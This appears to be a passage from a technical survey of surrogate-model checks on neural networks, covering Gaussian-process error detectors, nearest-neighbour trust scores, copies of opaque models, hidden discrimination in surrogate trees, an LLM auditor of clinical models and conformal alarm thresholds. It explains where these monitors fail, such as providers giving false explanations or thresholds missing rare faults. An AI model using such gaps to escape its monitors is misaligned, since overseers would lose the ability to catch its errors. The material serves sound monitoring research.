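*Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) applies this to networks that predict a number. Its method, RIO, leaves the trained network unchanged. RIO computes each training example's residual, the true value minus the network's output, and fits a sparse Gaussian process to those residuals.

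The kernel is the sum of two squared-exponential kernels, one over the network's inputs and one over its outputs. The output kernel helps when errors depend on the prediction, for example when a network underestimates most large values. The variance is close to zero only if a new case resembles known cases in both input and output.

At runtime, RIO adds the predicted residual to the network's output. If the network in the example above gave 10.0 at x = 1, the corrected output would be 10.8, with a 95% interval from about 9.6 to 12.0. An engineer can turn this into a surrogate check by choosing a tolerable error and raising an alarm when the predicted probability of exceeding it is too high. With a tolerance of 2, that probability is about 2% at x = 1 and 5% at x = 5. The predicted error at x = 5 is zero, so the 5% comes entirely from uncertainty.

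Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on 12 datasets. On a yacht-design dataset with 308 examples, it reduced the network's prediction error from 2.30 to 1.46. A version with only the output kernel reduced it to 1.88, so both kernels contributed.

### RED: predicting whether a classifier is right

A classifier picks a category, so there is no numerical error to predict. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, adapted RIO to this case under the name RED. The procedure has four steps:

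1. Give each training example a target of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if it did not.
2. Subtract the network's top probability, the one it assigned to its chosen category. A correct answer given with 95% confidence has a residual of 0.05, and a wrong one has a residual of −0.95.
3. Fit a sparse Gaussian process to the residuals, with one kernel over the inputs and one over the network's full list of class probabilities.
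4. For a new input, add the predicted residual to the top probability. The sum is the detection score, and a low score raises an alarm. The variance of the predicted residual indicates how far to trust the score.

Suppose a network assigns a top probability of 0.95 to each of two new inputs. The first resembles training examples that the network got wrong, so the Gaussian process predicts a residual of −0.30, which lowers the score to 0.65. The second resembles examples that the network got right, and a predicted residual of 0.04 raises its score to 0.99. A threshold of 0.8 on the score separates the two inputs, which no threshold on the network's own confidence could do.

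The score looks like a probability but isn't strictly one, because a normal distribution can go above 1 or below 0. Qiu and Miikkulainen judged RED by how well its scores rank errors below correct answers, and none of their five measures tests calibration. They leave the threshold to the user, who can choose one using validation data.

RED also needs errors to learn from. If the network classified every training example correctly, every residual would be positive or zero, and the Gaussian process could only learn to raise the network's confidence. Qiu and Miikkulainen call this the method's main limitation and suggest reserving some data that include at least one mistake. Even when the network makes some training errors, residuals from the training set tend to make it look more reliable than it is, because networks usually do better on their training examples than on new ones.

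### Trust Score, the nearest-neighbour rival

The main alternative needs no record of the network's errors. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score based only on distances to labelled examples. Their method first discards a fraction of each class's examples, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. It then computes

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

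If a photo is 2 units from the nearest cat and 1 unit from the nearest dog, the answer "cat" has a trust score of 0.5 and "dog" has a score of 2. A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have given a different answer. The trust score therefore measures how much the network disagrees with this classifier, which is a very simple surrogate that tries to predict the correct answer.

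The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the best possible guess from the input. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier probably agrees with it when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when the score is low. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the score predicts mistakes. Where the classes overlap, even the best possible guess is often wrong, so a network can make that guess, get a high trust score and still be wrong.

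The score worked better than the classifier's own confidence on inputs with a low or moderate number of dimensions, but high-dimensional inputs were harder. Distances can be measured in any representation of the data, and the later layers of a deep network generally worked better than raw inputs. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't measure absolute distance. An input 200 units from the nearest cat and 100 from the nearest dog gets the same score as the photo above, although it resembles neither animal. A Gaussian process would give it a high variance.

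### What the tests of RED found

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with other methods on 125 public tabular datasets, with ten runs on each. In every run they split the data at random, trained a new network and applied all the methods to it. Their main measure was average precision. To compute it, they ranked the outputs from most to least suspicious, took the alarm precision at each real error, and averaged those values. A random ranking scores about the same as the network's error rate.

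The table gives the number of datasets on which RED was significantly better or worse by average precision. The totals are below 125 because no comparison was possible on some datasets, such as those where the network made no mistakes.

| RED compared with | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's top probability | 87 | 35 | 0 |
| Trust Score | 53 | 44 | 16 |
| ConfidNet, a second neural network | 100 | 22 | 0 |
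| Gaussian process predicting correctness directly | 98 | 23 | 1 |
| Linear model fitted to RED's residuals | 77 | 43 | 0 |

The last two rows suggest that both the residual and the Gaussian process matter. The network's own top probability had a better average rank than every method except RED. Trust Score performed best on several datasets and worst on others.

The size of RED's lead depends on the measure. By AUROC, RED beat the top probability on 61 datasets, tied on 60 and lost on one. The setup favoured RED. Fitting a Gaussian process depends on its random starting values, so the researchers fitted 20 per run and reported the average of the best three, which they chose by the same measure they were reporting. An operator can't do this, because it requires knowing which new outputs are wrong. Qiu and Miikkulainen say that statistics from the training data can also identify good fits,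 but their results don't rely on this. They also ran Trust Score with its default settings, which skip outlier removal. The 87 wins probably overestimate how well RED would do for a user, though it's hard to guess by how much.

The networks in these tests were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For larger ones, the researchers turned to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photos in 10 and 100 classes. Average precision, in percent, was as follows:

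| Network and dataset | Top probability | Trust Score | Gaussian process predicting directly | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 40.7 | 49.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 6.4 | 52.5 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 29.2 | 73.4 |

RED's lead is statistically significant but small. For VGG16, it amounts to roughly three more real errors per hundred alarms, averaged over thresholds. Most of the score comes from the network's own confidence, which gets 47.1 alone. A Gaussian process that predicted correctness without starting from that confidence did worse than the confidence alone, and on the Wide ResNet it failed almost completely. On images, RED is therefore better described as a correction to the network's confidence than as an independent check.

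RED also did not use the images directly. All the methods took the network's logits as input. These are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, and for CIFAR-10 there are ten per photo. Both of RED's kernels therefore compared network outputs, and any two photos with the same logits got the same score. If the network gives an unusual truck the same logits as an ordinary car, RED will score the truck as if it were the car. On the tabular datasets, RED did use the original inputs, so it could pick up patterns that the network had missed.

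Later work also combines the two kinds of evidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes NeighborAgg, which merges Trust Score's use of neighbours with the classifier's output. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends this line of research with kernels over a network's successive layers.

### Unfamiliar inputs

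On an input far from all its training examples, RED's predicted residual returns to zero, as in the example at x = 5, so the score is the network's top probability. That probability is least reliable there, because deep networks tend to be most overconfident on unfamiliar data. An operator who wants a warning about such inputs needs a second threshold, on the variance. Qiu and Miikkulainen consider the return to the network's probability a strength and conclude that there is "almost no risk" in adding RED to a classifier.

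Qiu and Miikkulainen tested the variance by adding random noise points, scaled to match the real data, to each of the 125 test sets. The variance picked out the noise better than the network's top probability on 101 datasets and worse on 9. In a more realistic test, they mixed photos of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 photos. Average precision was 86.3% for the variance and 83.0% for the top probability, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

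They also report that the variance detects adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, but they tested this without attacking a network. They took training examples that the network had classified correctly, left them unaltered, and replaced the network's output by hand with a wrong class at 100% confidence. The variance beat the top probability on 122 datasets and lost on none. A kernel over both input and output should detect these samples, because the pairing conflicts with the training data. The top probability could not, because it was 100% for every one of them. We can't infer from this result how RED would perform against an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it.

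Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, built a detector for unfamiliar images. For each class, a Gaussian process serves as the surrogate and learns to predict the network's raw score from 32 numbers in one of its intermediate layers. The method compares the surrogate's predicted distribution for a new image with those for familiar images of the same class, and raises an alarm if the average difference is too large. It does not check whether the surrogate disagrees with the network. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of familiar images pass, and it needs no unfamiliar images for training.

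When the familiar images were handwritten digits, the detector flagged 76% of pictures of clothing and nearly all colour photos. When they were photos from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and scenes, it flagged only 18% to 51% of unfamiliar images, depending on their source, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.73. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the large variation within each ImageNet class, which makes the familiar region hard to model.

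The comparison with other methods is difficult to interpret. One method, an "energy" score, has AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09 on the ImageNet task. A useless score would get 0.5, so the energy score ranked the images almost perfectly backwards, and with its sign reversed it would have easily beaten the Gaussian process. Another method, based on Mahalanobis distance, did better than the Gaussian process on all six sources, but it had the advantage of using unfamiliar examples to set its threshold.

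### Runway centre lines

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate to predict the error of a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The network has about 100 layers and estimates the distance to the centre line from a wing-mounted camera. A full image has too many dimensions for a Gaussian process, so the researchers took features from one of the network's layers, compressed them further, and selected 600 examples for training. All the data came from a flight simulator.

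In conditions like those in training (noon, under clear or overcast skies), 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the Gaussian process's prediction and 91% fell within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a calibrated normal distribution. The process was therefore close to calibrated for ordinary errors, but errors more than two standard deviations from its prediction were almost twice as common as a calibrated model would produce.

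The predicted uncertainty rose in fog and at 6 pm, neither of which was in the training data. Asaadi and colleagues propose using such a rise as a runtime alarm for distribution shift. The uncertainty was also high for the first 350 or so images of one run in clear noon conditions, where some errors fell outside the two-standard-deviation range. The researchers suspect that their 600 examples covered that stretch of runway poorly. They had no accuracy requirement to test against, so the experiment gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. They also note that the surrogate inherits problems in the network's features, for example if two very different images produce similar features.

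In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues at NASA and Boeing use a surrogate differently, to analyse a similar taxiing system during design. The surrogate in their tool, SYSAI, takes conditions such as the starting position, the camera's brightness setting or the location of dirt on the lens, rather than a camera image, and predicts how far the aircraft will stray from the centre line. It is a type of model called DynaTrees, which divides the space of conditions into regions and fits a very simple model in each. SYSAI then chooses the next simulator run that would be most informative, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

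This search found that the taxiing network, trained on images from 9 am, did well until about 1 pm and then failed often because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. It also found that a black square ten pixels wide, simulating dirt on the lens, did little harm in most positions but a lot near the horizon or the front wheel.

SYSAI runs before deployment and raises no alarms, so it is not a surrogate check. But a surrogate check could use rules drawn from its map of safe conditions, such as disengaging the network when the image is too bright. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, move toward this by combining SYSAI with a runtime monitoring architecture. Related research now covers landing as well as taxiing, as in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*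 (2026).

### Gaussian processes and language models

A Gaussian process can't take a paragraph of text as input directly, because its kernel needs distances between lists of numbers. The large model's activations can supply those numbers. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual linear probe with a Gaussian process. This probe needs very few examples, and it distinguishes its own uncertainty, due to a lack of data, from the model's, due to activations that represent a concept only vaguely. It detected unfamiliar data about as well as standard methods.

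Another source is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate, small model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to check models that answer questions about text and images. Its method, SGPU, collects several answers from the large model to the same question, embeds each answer and computes the similarity between every pair. It then summarises the table of similarities by its eigenvalues.

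With perfect embeddings, the eigenvalues would be the sizes of the groups of answers that have the same meaning. If a model is asked ten times where a photo was taken and answers Paris seven times, Las Vegas twice and Tokyo once, the eigenvalues would be 7, 2 and 1, followed by seven zeros. A Gaussian process classifier learns from labelled examples how often each pattern of eigenvalues goes with a correct answer. Unlike RED, it outputs a probability between 0 and 1.

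Across eight datasets, SGPU had an average AUROC of 0.788, against 0.765 for the best existing method, and it still worked with only 200 labelled examples. Its expected calibration error of 0.115 was the lowest in the comparison, but it means that SGPU's probabilities were off by more than 11 percentage points on average. A general version, tested on models and datasets it had not been trained on, had almost no advantage, with an AUROC of 0.796 against 0.795 for the best rival. The large models had only three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's leading models.

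SGPU needs no access to the large model's internals, so it can check a commercial model through its public interface. The surrogate takes about a second or less per question, but the large model has to answer each question several times, which multiplies the compute it uses.

The method is weakest when the large model repeats the same error in every sample. If all the sampled answers are identical, the eigenvalues are the same whatever the question, so SGPU assigns the same probability to a right answer as to a wrong one. It can catch a repeated error only if the wording varies a little or a few samples give a different answer. Hoche and colleagues report some success with such cases. In one test, 4,058 sets of answers contained the same answer at least ten times, and SGPU gave low confidence to 304 of these sets that were wrong. They say this mitigates the problem but does not solve it,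 and note that SGPU never checks the facts in an answer.

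## What does a simple copy of a large model miss?

Training a surrogate to predict a large model's errors requires labelled examples of those errors. A simple copy is easy to build because it can be trained on the large model's own outputs, without labelled errors.

### Training a copy

Fitting a linear copy means choosing a weight for each input variable so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the large model's output.

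A decision tree takes more steps. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) illustrate the steps in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* with an imaginary bank whose customers are elves and ogres. The bank's opaque model approves loans only for elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. In a sample of ten applicants, three of the six elves and two of the four ogres earn more than that, so the model approves those three elves and refuses the other seven applicants.

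The tree-fitting algorithm looks for the question that best separates approvals from refusals. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini index:

Gini index = 1 − (share approved)² − (share refused)²

The index is 0 when everyone in the group gets the same answer and 0.5 for an even mix. If the algorithm splits the sample by salary, the five low earners score 0 and the five high earners, with three approvals and two refusals, score 0.48, for an average of 0.24. If it splits by species, the four ogres score 0 and the six elves 0.5, for a weighted average of 0.30. Salary gives the purer groups, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree. It then splits the high earners by species, and the finished tree matches the bank's model on all ten applicants.

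*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) also builds a set of if-then rules from trees. It fits 100 trees to the large model's outputs and turns their branches into rules. It keeps the rules that match the large model often enough, then builds the final set one rule at a time, always adding the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered.

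For a model that picks a category, fidelity is usually the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same output. For a model that predicts a number, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between copy and large model) / (sum of squared differences between the large model's outputs and their average)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always gives the average output scores 0.

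Neither measure uses the correct answer. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that copies with high fidelity to a neural network could still lack whatever made the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, a linear model trained directly on the data predicted better than the high-fidelity copy. An engineer who has true labels may therefore get a better surrogate by training it on them.

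### When a copy disagrees

Perfect copies exist for some opaque models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a method by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles any random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, into a single tree with identical outputs. A person might learn something from reading that tree, but running it beside the forest as a check would be pointless because it would never raise an alarm.

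An imperfect copy disagrees with the large model mostly where it is too simple to follow it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested copies that only had to imitate a neural network near one input, which should be easier than imitating it everywhere. The fidelity of linear copies and ordinary trees fell sharply as the networks gained layers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a copy of the whole model can also smooth over regions where the model behaves differently. It recommends flagging the regions where the copy is unreliable, because an alarm there gives little information about the large model.

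A copy is more useful for detecting change. Suppose a hospital's copy of a vendor's model disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs at installation, and later on 5% of the same kind of input. The vendor has probably changed the model, while the copy still gives the old answers. If the copy were perfect, a single disagreement would prove that the large model had changed, provided that the large model always gives the same output for the same input. The hospital could also resend a fixed set of old inputs every week and compare the answers, but that would only detect changes that affect those inputs.

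The disagreement rate can also rise because the inputs have changed. The copy learned to match the large model on one kind of input and may diverge from it on another. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a copy on the large model's outputs, runs both models on incoming data and passes their disagreements to a standard change detector. In tests on 19 data streams, the method detected changes without any true labels and was more conservative than the alternatives. Its alarms apply to the stream as a whole, not to particular outputs. It also misses cases where the correct answers change but the inputs don't, because both models behave as before and the disagreement rate stays the same.

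### Narrow faults

Average fidelity can hide a fault that affects few inputs. Suppose a large model is wrong on 0.5% of inputs, all of them patients who take a rare drug, and right on the rest. Among 10,000 patients, it makes 50 errors. Two copies each match it on 99% of patients:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements on the 50 faulty outputs | 50 | 0 |
| Disagreements elsewhere | 50 | 100 |
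| Fidelity | 99% | 99% |
| Could a reader of the copy find the fault? | No | Yes |
| Errors caught at runtime | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Copy A treats these patients like everyone else, which gives the right answer for them. It has missed the fault, so an auditor who reads it will find nothing wrong. As a runtime check, however, it catches every error, with an alarm precision of 50%. Copy B has learned the fault, so an auditor could find it there, but copy B will never raise an alarm about it. An auditor and a runtime check therefore need opposite kinds of copy, and the fidelity figure doesn't show which kind an engineer has.

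Simple copies tend to leave out rare exceptions. Yuan and colleagues' procedure stops when every remaining rule would add less than 0.5% of the cases that the rules can cover, so it would never add a rule for a fault that affects 0.4% of them. If a broader rule covers those cases, the copy behaves like copy A. If no rule does, the copy makes no prediction for them and so cannot disagree with the large model.

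Engineers can look for weak spots by measuring fidelity separately for each group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this by sex or race on datasets about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average. Giving the groups more equal weight in training reduced the gaps but did not remove them. Engineers can only check the groups they think of, and they may not think of patients on a rare drug.

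### A rule at the bottom of the tree

Even a copy that contains a fault may not make it obvious. Wilhelm and Zweig proved that when approval requires several independent conditions, a surrogate tree first tests the one that the fewest applicants meet. They had expected discrimination as blatant as the imaginary bank's to appear on one of the tree's first levels. In the sample of ten, 50% of applicants earn enough and 60% are elves, so salary comes before species. If the bank has other requirements that fewer applicants meet, the species test moves below those too, although no ogre gets a loan. With five requirements and 10% ogres, the species test can be on the fifth level while the bank approves about 59% of applicants (0.9⁵). A regulator who reads only the top levels to keep the tree manageable will not see the species test.

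Partial discrimination is even harder to spot. Suppose half of all applicants are ogres, and the bank refuses all low earners, approves all high earners, and approves middle earners only if they are elves. Wilhelm and Zweig show that up to half of all applicants can be middle earners without species reaching the top of the tree. When half are middle earners, the bank refuses a quarter of all applicants purely because they are ogres.

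Cutting the tree short hides the rule from a reader, but a runtime check that uses the shortened tree still flags each applicant who is denied a loan because of the rule. If the tree for the ten applicants stops after the salary question, it predicts approval for all five high earners. It then disagrees with the bank's model only on the two high-earning ogres, whom the bank's model rejects.

Wilhelm and Zweig point out that total exclusion is easy to find without a tree, by counting how many members of each group the bank approves.

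### The bouncer problem

The regulator in this example can at least examine a tree fitted to the bank's real decisions. A customer of an online service may get only a decision and whatever explanation the provider chooses to give. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

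A single explanation provably cannot expose a provider that lies about how its model reached a decision. A model is legitimate if it ignores the forbidden attributes. For any one applicant, half of all possible legitimate yes/no models return yes and half return no, so at least one legitimate model would have produced the same decision. The provider can explain that model instead of the one it used.

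Comparing several decisions can expose a provider's use of a forbidden attribute. If two applicants are identical in every legitimate attribute but get different answers, the provider must have used a forbidden one. Every discriminating model has at least one such pair, but finding it may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and swapped forbidden attributes between real customers. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped employment, sex/status, age and foreign nationality together, and in only 0.27% when they swapped sex/status alone.

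They estimate that a user would have to test 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction at the 4.25% rate. That seems too high, because if the pairs are independent, about 106 would be enough, and 160 would give 99.9% confidence. Either way, a provider could prevent the test by limiting queries. An operator who wants a copy of a vendor's model should therefore fit the copy to the model's actual outputs instead of relying on the vendor's explanations.

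### An audit with planted flaws

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They then made three flawed versions of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a blood pressure of 159.

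The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could query each of the 32 models but not look inside, and it wasn't told which ones had planted flaws. It audited each model three times, each time writing a formula that imitated the model and listing the problems it found.

The formulas had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for copies that an analyst fitted with 42 terms each. Their median length was 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could read one at a glance.

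GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression that reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder on the risk of death. This was the smallest of the planted reversals, but it still changed the predictions for 18% of patients. The formulas imitated logistic regressions best, with an average R² of 0.995, so high fidelity did not ensure that the auditor noticed the flaw.

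The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small jumps, while 15% of all checked reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor listed more problems for models without a planted flaw (17 on average) than for those with one (10). When it found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But most audits of models without a planted flaw also produced a list, so a user would still have to check the first item.

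The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds to look for, so the 96% success rate may not hold for flaws the instructions don't describe. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Recognising a reversed risk factor also requires medical knowledge from outside the model. The script had a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its training.

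A faithful copy also reproduces whatever noise the large model has learned. The auditor found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of variables.

### Replacing the large model

A simple model can replace the large model on inputs where the simple model is accurate. Two designs do this, and they are easy to mistake for surrogate checks.

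*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) puts a small classifier, the gate, in front of both models. The gate predicts from the input alone whether the simple model's error will exceed the large model's by no more than a chosen tolerance, and then only one of the two models runs. Engineers set the gate's threshold on labelled data by a conformal method, which can guarantee, for example, with 90% confidence that the simple model will exceed the tolerance on at most 20% of the inputs sent to it.

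In tests on 35 datasets, the large model was a forest of 1,500 trees and the simple model was a single tree. With a tolerance of 2 units and a 20% limit on the share of routed inputs that could exceed it, the gate sent 66% of inputs to the single tree, and 12% of those exceeded the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, it sent only 24%. When the single tree had to be at least as accurate as the forest, it was on 43% of inputs, but the gate could not identify those inputs and sent almost none. The guarantee covers routed inputs as a whole, so the share exceeding the tolerance can be higher within a subgroup, and the guarantee no longer holds if the inputs change.

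Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, first run a small model on the user's device. A supervisor checks the model's confidence, and if it is above a threshold, the system returns the model's answer. Otherwise, the system sends the input to a large remote model, and a second supervisor checks that model's confidence in its answer. If this is also low, the system gives no answer or uses a fallback. Engineers tune both thresholds, and the design has no formal guarantee.

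The system classified film reviews as positive or negative as accurately as the remote model, a version of GPT-3, while using that model for only 55% of reviews. With the second supervisor set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system declined to answer on 8% of reviews and was right on 92% of the rest.

Neither design checks the large model's answer against another model's. Uddin and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the large model, so an input counts as safe if the forest is off by 30 units and the single tree by 31. When the gate chooses the forest, the forest's output goes directly to the user. In Weiss and Tonella's design, the second supervisor judges the large model's answer only by that model's own confidence, so a confident error passes.

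The small model could have caught some of those errors. On questions about Wikipedia passages, Weiss and Tonella's combined system gave the exact answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the large model alone, so the small model must have been right on some questions that the large one got wrong. Running both models on every question and comparing their answers would have revealed where they disagreed, but would have cancelled the savings.

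## How is an alarm threshold set, and what can be guaranteed about it?

The conformal method that sets the gate's threshold in Uddin and colleagues' design can also set an alarm threshold. It puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, which calibrating the surrogate does not do by itself.

### Why rescaling probabilities is not enough

Engineers have two standard ways to calibrate a surrogate after training. Temperature scaling divides the surrogate's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the error frequency observed near that score, constrained so that a higher score never gets a lower frequency. Neither method reverses the order of two outputs, so calibration mostly changes the numerical values of the possible thresholds, and engineers still have to choose one.

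A calibrated probability is the chance that an output is wrong, given its score. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm, given that the output is acceptable. These can be very different. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated score states the probability that an output is correct. The score is 0.5% for 99% of outputs and 50% for the rest. An engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% might raise an alarm whenever the score is 1% or lower. Out of 100,000 outputs, this flags 99,000, of which 495 are correct. Another 500 correct outputs are among the 1,000 that pass. The false-alarm rate is therefore 495 out of 995, or about 50%.

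This example is extreme because the large model is almost always wrong. But when Sadhuka and colleagues applied isotonic regression to scores for real AI agents and used the target rate as the threshold, the false alarm rate also exceeded the target on some datasets.

### A threshold from ranks

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold using only the ranks of the scores, so the scores don't need to be accurate probabilities. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 1%. An engineer collects a calibration set of 999 outputs that people have confirmed as acceptable and that were not used to train the surrogate. (Here "calibration" means setting the threshold, not correcting probabilities.) The surrogate gives each output a suspicion score, and the check raises an alarm on any new output that scores above the 990th smallest score in the calibration set.

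When a new acceptable output from the same source as the 999 has its score ranked with theirs, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It causes a false alarm only if it scores above the 990th smallest of the 999, which puts its rank between 991 and 1,000. Those are 10 of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. Tied scores can only lower that chance.

For n calibration examples and a target rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

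⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1% target needs at least 99 examples. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than n, and no threshold exists.

The argument assumes that the 1,000 outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the surrogate's quality. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that conformal guarantees hold even when the scores are random noise. A surrogate with random scores would flag 1% of acceptable outputs, as guaranteed, but would also catch only 1% of errors.

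The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the rate varies between sets. With 999 examples and a 1% target, the rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and 46% give a rate above 1%. If the engineer's set is one of those 46%, the rate will stay above the target until someone recalibrates.

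A stricter threshold gives a stronger guarantee. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, an engineer with 999 examples must use the 995th smallest score, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.5% and lets more errors through. The stronger guarantee also needs more data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent acceptable examples. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299. One of Gao's four tests of probes had only 23 examples, so no threshold qualified and the check never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

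### When harmful outputs are rare

A 1% false-alarm rate may still be far too high. Suppose a large model produces one million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. A check with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Reviewers have to read about 112 flagged outputs for each harmful one they find. At two minutes per output, reviewing the day's alarms would take 42 people eight hours.

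The engineers can raise the threshold, but then the check catches fewer harmful outputs. The table assumes that scores of acceptable and harmful outputs follow two normal distributions of equal width. The last two rows keep the original threshold and add a second check that examines only flagged outputs and catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| Check | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
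|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% false-alarm rate | 46 | 100 | 31% |
| Second stage that repeats 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second stage that repeats 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate a hundredfold loses almost half of the true alarms. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% also requires about 30,000 confirmed acceptable outputs.

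The second stage looks better, and it runs on only 1% of outputs, so a check that costs 50 times as much per output would add only about half to the total cost. But the two stages may share errors, as the last row assumes, so engineers have to set the second threshold on acceptable outputs that the first stage has flagged. They would have to screen about 100,000 acceptable outputs to get 1,000 of these. The second stage also can't recover the ten harmful outputs that the first one missed. (Some systems escalate the uncertain cases instead of the flagged ones. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, sent 7 of 130 prompts to a larger model this way.)

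### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared conformal thresholds with standard calibration on an email filter in *ConformalGuard*. The filter does not check a large model, but the threshold problem is the same. They used 39,935 public emails, in which the unwanted class was 29% phishing and 71% ordinary spam. Three models scored each email. The researchers trained one of them, the small language model BERT, on the task, and simply asked the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability of phishing.

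The target was a false-alarm rate of 1%. The standard methods took their thresholds from a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal method used a separate set of 2,000. The results on 7,991 test emails were:

| Scorer | False-alarm rate, standard | Catch rate, standard | False-alarm rate, conformal | Catch rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
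| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The "standard" columns apply to both raw scores and temperature scaling, which gave identical results. Isotonic regression also matched them, except that BERT's false-alarm rate was 1.3%. Claude produced only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, compared with 1,176 for BERT. With so few values, rescaling can't separate emails that share a score.

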